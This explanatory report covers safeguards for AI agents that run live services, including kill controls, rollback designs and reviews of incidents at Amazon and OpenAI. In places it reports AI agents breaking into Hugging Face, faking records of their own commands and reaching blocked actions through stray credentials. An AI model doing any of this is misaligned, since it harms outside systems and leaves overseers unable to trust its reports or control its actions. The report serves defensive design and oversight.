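IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in process industries such as oil and chemicals, treats safeguards as layers. The ordinary controls are one layer and an automatic shutdown system is another. Engineers can count a layer in full only if it is independent of the other layers and of the fault that caused the problem. They can normally claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk for a safeguard that runs in the ordinary control system.

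As an invented example, suppose the shop's agent would attempt a ruinous deletion twice a year if it had no standing instructions against it. If the shop assumes that the instructions cut attempts tenfold, it expects one deletion every five years. Adding a block at the cloud provider that fails once in 100 attempts would reduce this to one every 500 years. But if the agent can find an administrator's credential that lifts the block, the expected rate returns to one every five years.

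The comparison with industrial plants is imperfect because a web shop's normal traffic changes from week to week, while the temperature at which a reactor's fuel melts does not. A limit based on last month's traffic may stop a legitimate repair during a sale. Rules such as "never delete the only copy of the orders" need less upkeep and are better suited to a protection layer.

### A simple controller in reserve

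Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes a way to use a capable controller that nobody can fully verify. Sha illustrates this with a program that has two methods for sorting a list, a fast one that might contain errors and a slow one simple enough to prove correct. The program runs the fast method first, restricting it so that it can rearrange items but not alter or lose any. If that method takes too long, or a quick check shows that the list is still out of order, the program uses the slow one, so the result is always correct and usually fast.

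The Simplex architecture applies the same idea to machines that move or heat up, and it works in five steps:

1. Engineers write down the limits that the machine must never exceed.
2. They build a simple controller and verify it.
3. They calculate the recoverable region, which is the set of conditions from which the simple controller can always bring the machine back without exceeding a limit.
4. The complex controller runs the machine, while a small program checks at short intervals whether the machine is still well inside that region.
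5. Before the machine can leave the region, the program hands control to the simple controller.

The program that makes the switch measures only the machine, so it does not need to evaluate whether the complex controller's reasoning is sound. Sha cites the Boeing 777, which has complex normal flight software and a second controller based on the older, simpler control laws of the 747.

In the shop, the agent is the complex controller. The simple one might be a script that shows new customers a waiting page while the payment program works through its queue. Suppose the shop starts losing orders when the queue reaches 12,000. The queue can grow by at most 400 orders a minute, the switch measures it once a minute, and the script needs five minutes to stop the growth. The switch must then act at

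12,000 − 400 × (1 + 5) = 9,600 orders.

Switching at 12,000 would be too late. If the agent could do something that made the queue grow by 2,000 a minute, the same calculation gives zero, so no switching point would be early enough. The shop would have to prevent that action in advance. Deletions also have to be prevented in advance, because one command can take a system from healthy to unrecoverable. Simplex therefore suits faults that develop gradually, but it needs fixed limits alongside it for sudden ones.

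### Limits for live software

The firmest limit on deletion is for the provider to refuse it. If the agent needs to delete things, the provider can delay each deletion, as Railway now does after the PocketOS case. The shop can also cap the number of deletions. A cap of ten records an hour would barely slow ordinary repairs, but the shop would lose only a few entries before morning instead of the whole customer list.

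Rate limits apply to reversible actions too. An agent that restarts a server, sees no improvement and restarts it again can keep a service down, even though each restart is harmless on its own. The shop might allow each server one restart every ten minutes and let no more than a fifth of the servers restart at once.

A staged rollout, like those that Malhotra's agent runs at Anthropic, gives a change to a small share of customers first. In the shop, a separate release program should decide whether to widen that share or reverse the change, without consulting the agent. Each stage has to last long enough to reveal a fault. Suppose the shop has 100 purchases a minute and the change breaks 5 per cent of them. If 1 per cent of customers get the change for ten minutes, they make about ten purchases, and the chance that none fails is

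0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

The faulty change would usually pass. With 10 per cent of customers, the same ten minutes cover about 100 purchases, and the chance of seeing no failure drops to 0.6 per cent.

Backups belong in a separate account, where the agent has no login and nobody can delete a copy before a set date. The shop also has to practise restoring them, because a restore usually erases whatever was recorded after the copy was made. If the shop restores its 2 a.m. copy at 9 a.m., it loses seven hours of orders. *DART* (2026), a study of how agents recover from failed steps, concludes that saved copies are necessary but not enough if later work has to survive. The system also needs a rule for deciding which rollbacks are compatible with that work. In the shop's case, someone would have to re-enter the later orders from the payment company's records.

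Two people should approve any irreversible action, and the cloud provider should check both approvals, because an agent with a stray credential can bypass a check made by the harness. Permissions should also expire. A credential that allows one rollback within 30 minutes is useless to an agent that finds it a week later. But a credential may expire halfway through a repair, so the release program should have its own permission to finish or reverse the step.

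A stop control must work even if the agent ignores it, so a message telling the agent to stop is not enough. The control has to withdraw the agent's credentials at the provider, along with any others the agent could have read, and cancel commands that are still waiting. The control needs its own login, which the agent does not have. Withdrawing credentials cannot undo a command that the provider has already carried out, so the control should also start the program that brings the task to its safe state.

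### An undo that restores the earlier state

The most ambitious attempt to give agents a general undo is by Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*. Their system uses separate AI agents to detect a fault, diagnose it and repair it. The detecting and diagnosing agents can only read. Each repair is a transaction of at most 20 commands, and the system records the starting state before it begins. It then measures severity as a weighted sum of alerts, broken service promises and unhealthy machines:

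severity = *w*₁ × alerts + *w*₂ × broken promises + *w*₃ × unhealthy machines.

If severity is no higher after the repair than before, the change stays. Otherwise, the undo agent reverses every command, starting with the latest. Despite its name, the undo agent is a mechanical program that works through a list. Commands with no known undo are forbidden or altered. For example, a command to delete a file is changed to move it to a backup disk.

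Chen and colleagues call the result transactional no-regression. Every completed repair leaves severity the same or lower, and undoing a failed one returns severity to its earlier value, so no sequence of repairs can leave severity higher than it started. In one of their examples, a bad program version raises severity from 15 to 30, and the undo brings it back to 15.

The proof assumes that only one agent makes changes at a time and that the undo restores everything. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect undo is difficult in practice, particularly when an action affects something outside the system. A rollback cannot unsend an email, for example. The guarantee also covers only the state after each transaction, so the shop's customers in the example would still experience the period at severity 30.

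The formula can also allow a repair that does more harm than good. Suppose an alert has a weight of 1, a broken promise 2 and a disabled machine 3. A shop with four alerts and one broken promise then has a severity of 6. A repair that clears the alerts but disables a machine lowers the severity to 5, so the change stays. If the agent destroys data that no alert covers, the severity does not rise.

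On two sets of simulated cloud failures, STRATUS's repairs succeeded at least 1.5 times as often as those of earlier agents. Its designers credit its ability to undo a failed attempt and try again.

### Reading before writing

*AOI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates the agents more strictly. The planning agent has no direct access to the live system. It can send a probe, which only reads, or an executor, which can make changes but only with commands on an approved list. The planner sees only a summary of their output, which another program produces with the help of a model.

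They compared this design with STRATUS on 86 tasks from AIOpsLab, a collection of simulated incidents. The headline success rate of 66.3 per cent counts a task as solved if any of five attempts worked. A live service does not usually allow five attempts, and the average for a single attempt was 38.6 per cent. Only 13 of the tasks required a repair, and single-attempt results on these show how much the choice of model matters.

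| Model | System around it | Repairs that worked, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Basic agent | 1 |
| GPT-4o mini | STRATUS | 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | AOI | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Basic agent | 10 |

Yang and colleagues attribute AOI's gains to separating reading from writing. But AOI also stores and summarises evidence differently, and STRATUS's diagnosing agents cannot write either, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. A stronger model without this separation made the most repairs. However, the table counts successes but not the damage from failed attempts, so this result does not justify leaving the separation out.

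According to the paper, premature repairs by STRATUS did cause some of that damage, corrupting the system and setting off further failures. The paper gives no count, but if it is right, either the undo did not restore everything or the severity score did not reflect the harm.

### Repairs written in advance

When a repair goes wrong, an agent can work out its own remedy or follow one written beforehand. Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) compared the two approaches in *AIR*, using agents built on GPT-5. Each of their prewritten rules names the tool that triggers it, describes in plain language what counts as an incident, and gives the steps for dealing with it. For example, if an agent copies a sensitive file into an unprotected folder, one rule requires it to delete the copy and then check that no other sensitive files are exposed.

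In the comparison, the researchers removed the steps and left the agent to improvise.

| Setting | Successful remedies, written steps | Successful remedies, improvised | Average time, written | Average time, improvised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated household | 92% | 81% | 22 s | 29 s |
| Web browser | 98% | 77% | 26 s | 35 s |

The gap in the browser setting may be smaller than it looks, because the two percentages seem to be measured against different totals. The 98 per cent for written steps matches 43 remedies for the 44 incidents the agent detected, while the 77 per cent matches 36 out of all 47 incidents in the main test. Measured against all 47, written steps would have succeeded 91 per cent of the time.

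The researchers left programming agents out of this comparison, although programming is the setting closest to live operations, because much of the damage these agents did, such as deleting files, could not be undone. When a model wrote the rules, it sometimes prescribed remedies that nobody could carry out, such as "restore deleted file". A written recovery plan helps only if an engineer has first made sure that the backup exists.

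AIR also has the agent write a new rule after each incident to prevent a repeat. When the researchers ran the same 100 programming tasks three times, incidents fell from 54 to 6 and then to none. This shows that the agent can block faults it has already seen, but repeating the same tasks does not test it on new ones.

### Trying the repair in a copy

Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, describe GuardedAct, which tries each repair in a simulated copy before it reaches the live system. A language model first proposes repairs from a list of five types, such as restarting a program or restoring an earlier configuration. The copy consists of simple stand-ins for the real programs. It replays the last five minutes of measurements and predicts how each repair would affect other services over the next minute. The predicted damage is

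*B* = the sum, over nearby services, of (share of traffic × fraction of the time that the service is degraded).

GuardedAct then combines this with a fixed score, *r*, for how easily someone could reverse that type of repair. A configuration change scores 0.90 and a restart 0.10. The rollback confidence is

1 − (*B* ÷ *B*max) × (1 − *r*),

where *B*max is the highest damage predicted for any repair proposed in the same incident. At 0.6 or above, the repair goes ahead automatically. Below that, a person has to review it.

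The researchers planted five kinds of fault in a test application and ran each 100 times.

| Method | Recovered within five minutes | Healthy services damaged by the repair | Average time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model acts freely | 64.0% | 25.6% | 59.6 s |
| Model chooses from five types of repair | 78.0% | 14.2% | 52.6 s |
| GuardedAct | 87.4% | 5.2% | 61.4 s |

More than half of the reduction in damage came from the list of five permitted repairs, which requires no simulation. Introducing such a list would be much easier for the shop than building an accurate copy of its systems. GuardedAct sent 35 per cent of its actions to a person. An average recovery time of about a minute leaves hardly any time for that person to wake up and read the proposal, so real repairs would take longer.

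The formula has two flaws that do not show in the averages. First, it measures each proposal's predicted damage relative to the worst proposal, so adding a worse one raises the confidence of the others. If a restart with a predicted damage of 0.22 is the only proposal, it is also the worst, so its confidence is 1 − 1 × 0.9 = 0.10 and a person must review it. If the model also proposes something with a predicted damage of 2.2, the confidence for the same restart rises to 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.91, and it goes ahead. Second, a configuration change never scores below 0.90, so it always goes ahead, however much damage the copy predicts. An absolute limit on *B* would correct both flaws.

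Testing a repair in a copy can also fail to reveal the agent's mistake. Cai and colleagues note that a repair aimed at the wrong service may look safe in the copy and go ahead. If Claude proposed adding servers because it had mistaken a loss of stored results for a rise in demand, the test would probably show no damage.

These safeguards differ in how much they still depend on a model.

| Design | Decided by fixed rules | Decided by a model |
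|---|---|---|
| STRATUS | Which commands each agent may send; how to undo them | The diagnosis and the repair |
| AOI | Which commands may change the system | Whether the evidence justifies a repair; part of what the planner sees |
| AIR | When to check for an incident | Whether an incident has happened; how to carry out the remedy; the new rule |
| GuardedAct | Predicted damage; the threshold | The list of proposals, which also sets the scale for damage |

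AIR depends most on the model, because the agent that may have caused an incident also decides whether one has happened. STRATUS's undo depends on the model least, although in the formal description the agent that makes the repair also compares the severity before and after it. A separate program could easily make that comparison.

All four groups used test environments. Zhao and colleagues, who grade evidence in this field, point out that tests with planted faults can show which system is more accurate, but not how a system behaves when faults arise naturally. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) finds that the evidence for practices such as rollback and checking an agent's actions also comes mainly from code repositories and testbeds. For now, the case for the simpler limits rests more on decades of use in other industries than on these experiments.

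### One repair through all the gates

Suppose the shop's payment program is running out of memory again. This time the agent diagnoses the fault correctly and asks to roll the program back. The times in this example are invented.

| Time | What happens | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | The agent requests the rollback and, to free space, the deletion of an old disk | The provider issues a 30-minute credential for the rollback and refuses the deletion, which needs two engineers |
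| 02:02 | The earlier version runs in a copy | A test program, not the agent, confirms that purchases succeed |
| 02:05 | The rollback begins | The release program records the current version and sends 5 per cent of customers to the earlier one |
| 02:15 | Fewer purchases fail on the earlier version | The release program raises the share to 25 per cent |
| 02:18 | Purchase measurements stop arriving | The release program holds at 25 per cent, blocks further changes by the agent and phones the engineer |
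| 02:24 | Memory is nearly full on a server with the faulty version | A fixed script restarts servers one at a time |
| 02:28 | The engineer has not answered | The alarm service phones a colleague |
| 02:30 | The agent's credential expires | The release program keeps the 25 per cent in place |
| 02:45 | The colleague restores the measurements and sees fewer failures on the earlier version | The colleague approves the rest of the rollback |

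The hardest moment comes at 02:18, when the measurements are lost. Without them, the release program cannot distinguish a successful repair from a failing one, so it must not treat the absence of errors as a sign of success. For most new releases, it would be safe to return everyone to the previous version. Here the previous version is the faulty one, and the version the agent is restoring has been measured for only ten minutes, so holding at 25 per cent limits the harm from either.

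The restart script acts as the simple controller in Sha's design. It reads each server's memory directly, so it does not need the missing measurements. It cannot remove the fault, but it keeps the shop open until someone answers.

If the agent had chosen the wrong program, the first stage would have shown no improvement, and the release program would have reversed the change. But if the test purchases had been flawed, for instance because they used only one kind of card, the same bad repair could have passed several gates. The shop should therefore use different measurements for the trial in the copy and the staged rollout.

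### When nobody answers

Nobody was in charge between 02:18 and 02:45, and the repair was on hold. Engineers have to decide in advance whether work should stop or continue when nobody responds. If it continues until someone objects, an unanswered phone call has the same effect as permission.

Under its new 30-minute rule, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can show the alert is false. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes how such an alert arises. The monitor's first stage inspects the model's internal activity at every step and passes anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators, which look for a likely breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) repeated the commitment eight days later and promised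 clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

The rule as published still relies on people, because it does not stop the work by itself if nobody responds to the alert. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring flags a concern. With another 30 minutes to assess the concern, an hour could pass before the work pauses.

The shop could give the agent permission to make changes for only ten minutes at a time, so that stopping it does not depend on someone pressing the button. A separate program renews the permission while the monitors are healthy and no severe alert is open. After a severe alert, only a person can renew it. If nobody does, the permission expires and the release program puts the task into its safe state. Pausing is easier for OpenAI in one respect, because it can pause an experiment without closing a shop. Pausing an operations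 agent has to mean putting its current task into a safe state, which may involve keeping some servers running or restarting others.

### What the safeguards cost

Safeguards slow repairs and use extra computing power. GuardedAct's simulation added about eight seconds per action, which hardly matters in an outage of several minutes. AIR's checks made harmless tasks take 1.4 times as long. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors, and says that its new security requirements have caused great cost and delay to its research. The shop in the example above lost sales during the 40 minutes that the staged rollback took to reach a decision, which an unrestricted agent might have made in two.

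Stricter safeguards also stop more good repairs. When Cai and colleagues raised GuardedAct's threshold from 0.3 to 0.9, the share of harmful outcomes fell from 12 per cent to below 2 per cent. But recovery fell from 94 to 65 per cent, and the share of actions that needed a person rose from 5 to 80 per cent. At the higher threshold, the engineer is doing most of the on-call work again, and may start approving proposals without reading them.

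Nuclear plants reduce false shutdowns by voting. If a single sensor wrongly calls for a stop 1 per cent of the time, and the system stops only when at least two of three independent sensors agree, the chance of a false stop is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03 per cent.

The same vote helps with missed faults. If each sensor independently misses 5 per cent of faults, two or more of the three will miss the same fault only about 0.7 per cent of the time. The shop could apply the vote to test purchases, real orders and the payment company's figures. The gain is smaller if all three reach the release program over one network.

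A safeguard can also cause the outage it should prevent. In 2021, Facebook's smaller sites withdrew from the internet because of a feature designed as a protection. *Inside OpenAI's December Service Outage* describes a similar case from December 2024, when OpenAI installed a new monitoring service to make its systems more reliable. Thousands of machines then overloaded the servers that manage them with requests, and services including ChatGPT went down. According to OpenAI's incident report, engineers soon knew the cause but had trouble removing the new service because they needed the overloaded servers to do so. Monitors, limits and stop controls therefore need the same staged rollout as any other change, and a way to remove them that still works when the system they protect is down.

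## When the developer investigates its own tool

When a web shop uses an agent supplied by another company, both companies keep records and can check each other's account of an outage. A developer that runs its own tool holds all the records and has to choose whether to blame its product or its staff.

### What Amazon has at stake

Amazon sells AI agents and also uses them to run its own services. GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* says this makes any story about AI-caused outages particularly unwelcome to the company. Amazon also wants its staff to use the tools. Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025) describes a memo that steered engineers towards Amazon's own products and said the company did not plan to support more third-party AI development tools.

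Besides the target of 80 per cent weekly use, staff could compare how many tokens (the units of text a model processes) they had used. The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*, citing the Financial Times, reports that some employees gave agents unnecessary tasks to raise their totals. According to Mint's *Amazon tells staff to stop using AI just to use AI*, a group of employees had informally built one such leaderboard, and Amazon shut it down in May 2026.

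In October, Amazon's engineering leaders went further in a memo to staff, which Terkowitz (2026) published in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. They admit that Amazon had sometimes measured token use and adoption because results were hard to measure. They call these metrics "deeply flawed" and warn that treating them as targets could do harm. They also say the metrics have so far correlated well with the results that matter, so the company still has reason to want high use.

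A manager whose team is supposed to use a tool more has a reason not to list it among the causes of an outage, though none of these sources shows a manager doing this. Engineers may have reasons to blame the tool. Someone who made a mistake would look better, and staff who resent the usage targets, or the roughly 30,000 job cuts between October 2025 and January 2026, may be more willing to tell a newspaper that AI was at fault.

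### Where the interest can act

A developer makes several decisions between an outage and the published account of it, and its interest in the tool can affect each one.

| Decision | A choice that protects the tool | What an outsider would need to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Record an engineer's error and leave out the advice behind it | The full list of contributing causes |
| Scope | Examine one week and leave out earlier incidents | A count of all incidents over a longer period |
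| Disclosure | Publish only what a newspaper has already found | A rule, set in advance, on which incidents to publish |
| Timing | Wait until customers have lost interest | The dates on which staff learned each fact |

Nobody has to lie to make any of these choices. If the shop's agent recommends the wrong rollback and an engineer approves it, "the engineer approved a faulty change" is a true account of the outage, but the agent's other customers would have no reason to be careful after reading it.

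### Amazon's outages of March 2026

In early March 2026, four high-severity incidents hit Amazon's shopping site within a week. During one of them, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for six hours. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the site's infrastructure, put the incidents on the agenda of a weekly operations meeting on 10 March.

Staff prepared a document for the meeting. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), an article in Fortune, reports that the Financial Times saw two versions. The first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, and somebody removed that reference before the meeting. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026), also in Fortune, credits the report of the removal to CNBC and says that both CNBC and the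 Financial Times had seen internal documents with the original wording. The wording is therefore fairly well attested, though both could have had the same source.

Tom's Hardware's *Amazon calls engineers to address issues caused by use of AI tools* gives more of the Financial Times' account of the document. The document listed the use of generative AI tools whose safeguards were "not yet fully established" among the contributing factors. CNBC reported that Treadwell planned to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shop.

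Amazon replied in a public post on 11 March that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools. In that incident, it said, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI", because its systems had let the engineer's error spread further than it should have. It also said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code or AWS. Roytburg quotes the sentence about the wiki with "an agent" where Amazon's post has "an AI tool", so either the magazine misquoted it or Amazon changed the wording.

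The two sides also disagree about the remedy. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague to approve AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing this requirement. "Controlled friction" could mean formal approval, a slower release or another automatic test.

Amazon adds that the Financial Times corrected some of its initial assertions. Amazon does not list the corrections, so a reader of the post cannot tell how much of the original story they affect. It also does not mention the deleted wording.

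### How both accounts could be true

Much of the apparent contradiction arises because Amazon's statement covers outages in a single week, while the deleted wording concerned a pattern over several months. Amazon could have had one AI-related incident that week and several others since the previous summer.

The two sides also use different categories. If an engineer writes a change on an AI tool's advice, the change is AI-assisted but contains no AI-written code. Amazon's denial about AI-written code therefore addresses the reports that AI wrote the faulty code but does not contradict the document.

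The word "unrelated" is harder to defend. If the engineer would have made the same change without the tool, its advice did not matter. Otherwise the advice was one cause of the outage, along with the old wiki page and the missing limit on how far an error could spread. Palcuie complains that Claude's postmortems name a single cause when real incidents have several, and the same complaint applies to Amazon's explanation. Leaving out the tool's advice matters to Amazon's customers because they have outdated wikis too. They might want the tool to show the age of any page it relies on, but they would have no reason to ask if they believed the incident had nothing to do with AI.

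Outsiders can't see the evidence that would settle the dispute. After the Kiro outage of December 2025, Amazon described its Correction of Error process, an internal review it has used for more than two decades. A review of the March incidents would presumably record what the tool advised and what the engineer did with it. Outsiders also don't know who deleted the reference to AI, or why. An editor might have removed it because it was embarrassing, or because the incidents did not support it.

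Even an undisputed count would reveal little about how safe the tool is. Suppose AI tools had a part in one of four incidents. To compare the risk of an AI-assisted change with that of any other change, one also has to know what share of all changes are AI-assisted. If the share is half, the ratio of the two risks is

(0.25 ÷ 0.5) ÷ (0.75 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 0.33,

so AI-assisted changes are a third as risky as the others. If the share is a tenth, the ratio is

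(0.25 ÷ 0.1) ÷ (0.75 ÷ 0.9) = 3,

and they are three times as risky. Amazon does not give the share in its reply, and four incidents are too few for a reliable estimate anyway.

Public databases do not solve this problem, because they draw on the same press reports. OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026) is an incident monitor entry with an AI-written summary. It attributes outages at both the online shop and AWS to poorly reviewed AI-generated code. Amazon denies both claims, and the monitor carries a notice that its contents are not the OECD's official views. Counting incidents from such entries would mean treating disputed claims as facts.

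*2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, an opinion piece in Last Week in AWS, finds Amazon's reaction more revealing than the outages. After an ordinary outage, AWS posts a short notice and sometimes a summary, and the piece praises the company for taking responsibility for such failures. After reports that AI was involved, Amazon published two rebuttals of the Financial Times in three weeks. This difference is consistent with a company protecting a product. But newspapers seldom run prominent stories about the causes of routine outages, so Amazon would have had fewer reasons to rebut them.

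### The case for the developer

A developer is still well placed to investigate its own tool. It has the logs, the people who built the system, and the exact version of the model, which is needed to rerun the agent and test what influenced it. It can also start immediately, while an outside investigator who needed a week to get access could not help during a six-hour outage.

Amazon also has a commercial reason to find the real cause, because it loses sales every hour its checkout is down. It says it holds internal reviews whether or not an incident affected customers. Staff may also be more candid in a review that stays inside the company. If drafts were likely to appear in a newspaper, a cautious engineer might never have written that AI was a factor.

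These are good reasons to let the developer investigate, but weaker reasons to let it control what others learn. A company can repair a fault and gain from the repair without telling anyone the fault existed. Its customers, who may run the same tool with the same weakness, would benefit from knowing. Outside investigators can help inform them if the developer gives the investigators enough access and does not choose what they publish.

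### Six days at OpenAI

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI tried a partly independent inquiry with METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. OpenAI asked for the review, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The reviewers took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, which they estimated was worth about $400,000.

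OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July. Forlini gives narrower dates, 7 to 13 July, and almost all the reviewers' data came from those days. The parties agreed on seven questions about what the agents did and why. Six resembled questions METR had previously proposed for such inquiries. OpenAI requested the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

The agreement left out how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, the extent of the security breach, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and repairs, and how the behaviour had arisen in training. OpenAI received two early alerts within the agreed dates, on 27 June and 5 July, but the reviewers had no mandate to ask why its staff did not act on them sooner, so the explanation of that failure still comes from OpenAI.

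The reviewers' access improved as the work went on. OpenAI first planned for them to spend two days on site, then invited them back twice, for six days in total. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They later received a larger set from a simpler search for agents that had used a shared message board, bringing the total to about 1,300. All the transcripts included the agents' raw reasoning.

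Wijk and colleagues checked whether this set was complete by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. From this they estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. They say the later visits, which needed OpenAI's permission, led them to expand and revise their report significantly, so a review limited to the original two days would have been much weaker.

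The reviewers could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the internal model that made up about 95 per cent of the agents involved. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use that model either.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work, and it removed some details of how the internal model was trained and used. The reviewers state that, unless they say otherwise, no redaction concealed anything important to their conclusions. This statement is a useful safeguard because readers cannot otherwise tell whether the missing details matter. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and in response the reviewers corrected errors and changed some of the emphasis and tone.

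Some of the evidence may be unreliable. Agents had faked the record of some of their commands in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The cases the reviewers found were small, obvious tests, but the reviewers could not rule out subtler ones. They had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. The reviewers saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed. A model from another company would have avoided that particular conflict of interest, if OpenAI had been willing to send it the transcripts.

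METR and Redwood did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not verify it. Forlini notes that OpenAI left out the exact prompt it had given the agents, and that Hugging Face's account, published on 29 July, contained more technical evidence. Hugging Face had its own logs because the agents had attacked its servers. When an agent breaks only its developer's systems, there may be no outside victim with a second set of records.

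### How an air accident inquiry works

Federal law gives the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) the job of investigating air accidents, so it doesn't need an invitation. It is separate from the Federal Aviation Administration, the regulator whose own decisions may have contributed to an accident. NTSB investigators can demand documents and take charge of the wreckage and the flight recorders.

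| Question | Amazon, March 2026 | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | NTSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who opens the inquiry? | Amazon | OpenAI, by invitation | The NTSB, under federal law |
| Who sets its scope? | Amazon | OpenAI chose the dates; both sides agreed on the questions | The NTSB |
| Who holds the evidence? | Amazon | OpenAI, which shared copies | The NTSB can take possession of it |
| Who publishes? | Amazon, when it chooses | The reviewers, after OpenAI's redactions | The NTSB |

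The NTSB still depends on the industry's expertise. It brings in manufacturers and airlines as parties to an investigation, and their engineers help establish the facts. The parties can propose conclusions, but the board decides on the probable cause. A developer could likewise contribute its knowledge without having the final say, which answers much of its case for investigating its own tool.

The board also controls what the parties disclose. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. That June, the NTSB cut off Boeing's access to investigative information after the company discussed the unfinished investigation with reporters. In the OpenAI investigation, OpenAI itself decided what the investigators could publish.

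Even an investigator with legal powers cannot recover evidence that nobody recorded. Boeing had no documents showing who had removed and refitted the panel at its factory. Someone investigating an AI agent would face the same difficulty if the developer had not kept enough to rerun the agent. NTSB inquiries also often take a year or more, and the board can only recommend changes. Such inquiries would be far too slow and expensive for most software outages. They would suit a small number of serious cases, which someone other than the developer would have to choose.

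The law also bars courts from admitting the board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which makes cooperation less risky for companies. A similar rule for AI incidents could preserve some of the candour of a private review.

### What the rules and promises require

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside it, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The same month, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would match this. An embedded evaluator could examine how a company uses its own tools without waiting for an invitation after each incident. But both promises are voluntary, and an evaluator whose job is to test new models might have no authority to investigate an outage.

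Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An audit of those controls could cover an agent that runs live systems, but the accord has no legal force and Amazon did not sign it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest AI models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the definition concerns deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to evade controls or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. An agent deleting a billing service by mistake would not count. The largest developers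 must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks posed by internal use of their models.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act's preamble exempts some purely internal uses of a company's own model, but under the same preamble, models posing systemic risk should always be covered. Using an agent to keep a public service running is hardly a purely internal use anyway. A serious incident must involve harm such as a death, a breach of fundamental rights, serious damage to property, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act also has reporting rules for high-risk AI systems, but in July 2026 the EU postponed the main duties for these systems until December 2027 and August 2028.

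| Rule or promise | Legally binding? | Does it reach internal use? | Would it cover an ordinary outage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | No | It could, depending on the terms | Only if the terms include operations |
| White House accord | No | It could, through internal controls | Only if the auditor examines operations |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Yes, for catastrophic risk | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes, for the most powerful models | Only if it causes serious harm |

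Under both laws, the developer is the first to judge whether an incident qualifies, so its interest can still affect the classification. The reports go to officials rather than customers.

A developer could reduce the problem without waiting for a new law. Before its next outage, it could publish its criteria for disclosing incidents and ask an outsider to choose a few internal reviews each year to check fully. When an engineer makes a change, the developer could also record whether it was AI-assisted, before anyone knows whether it will fail. Amazon could then use those records to report what share of its changes were AI-assisted and what share of its incidents involved such changes.
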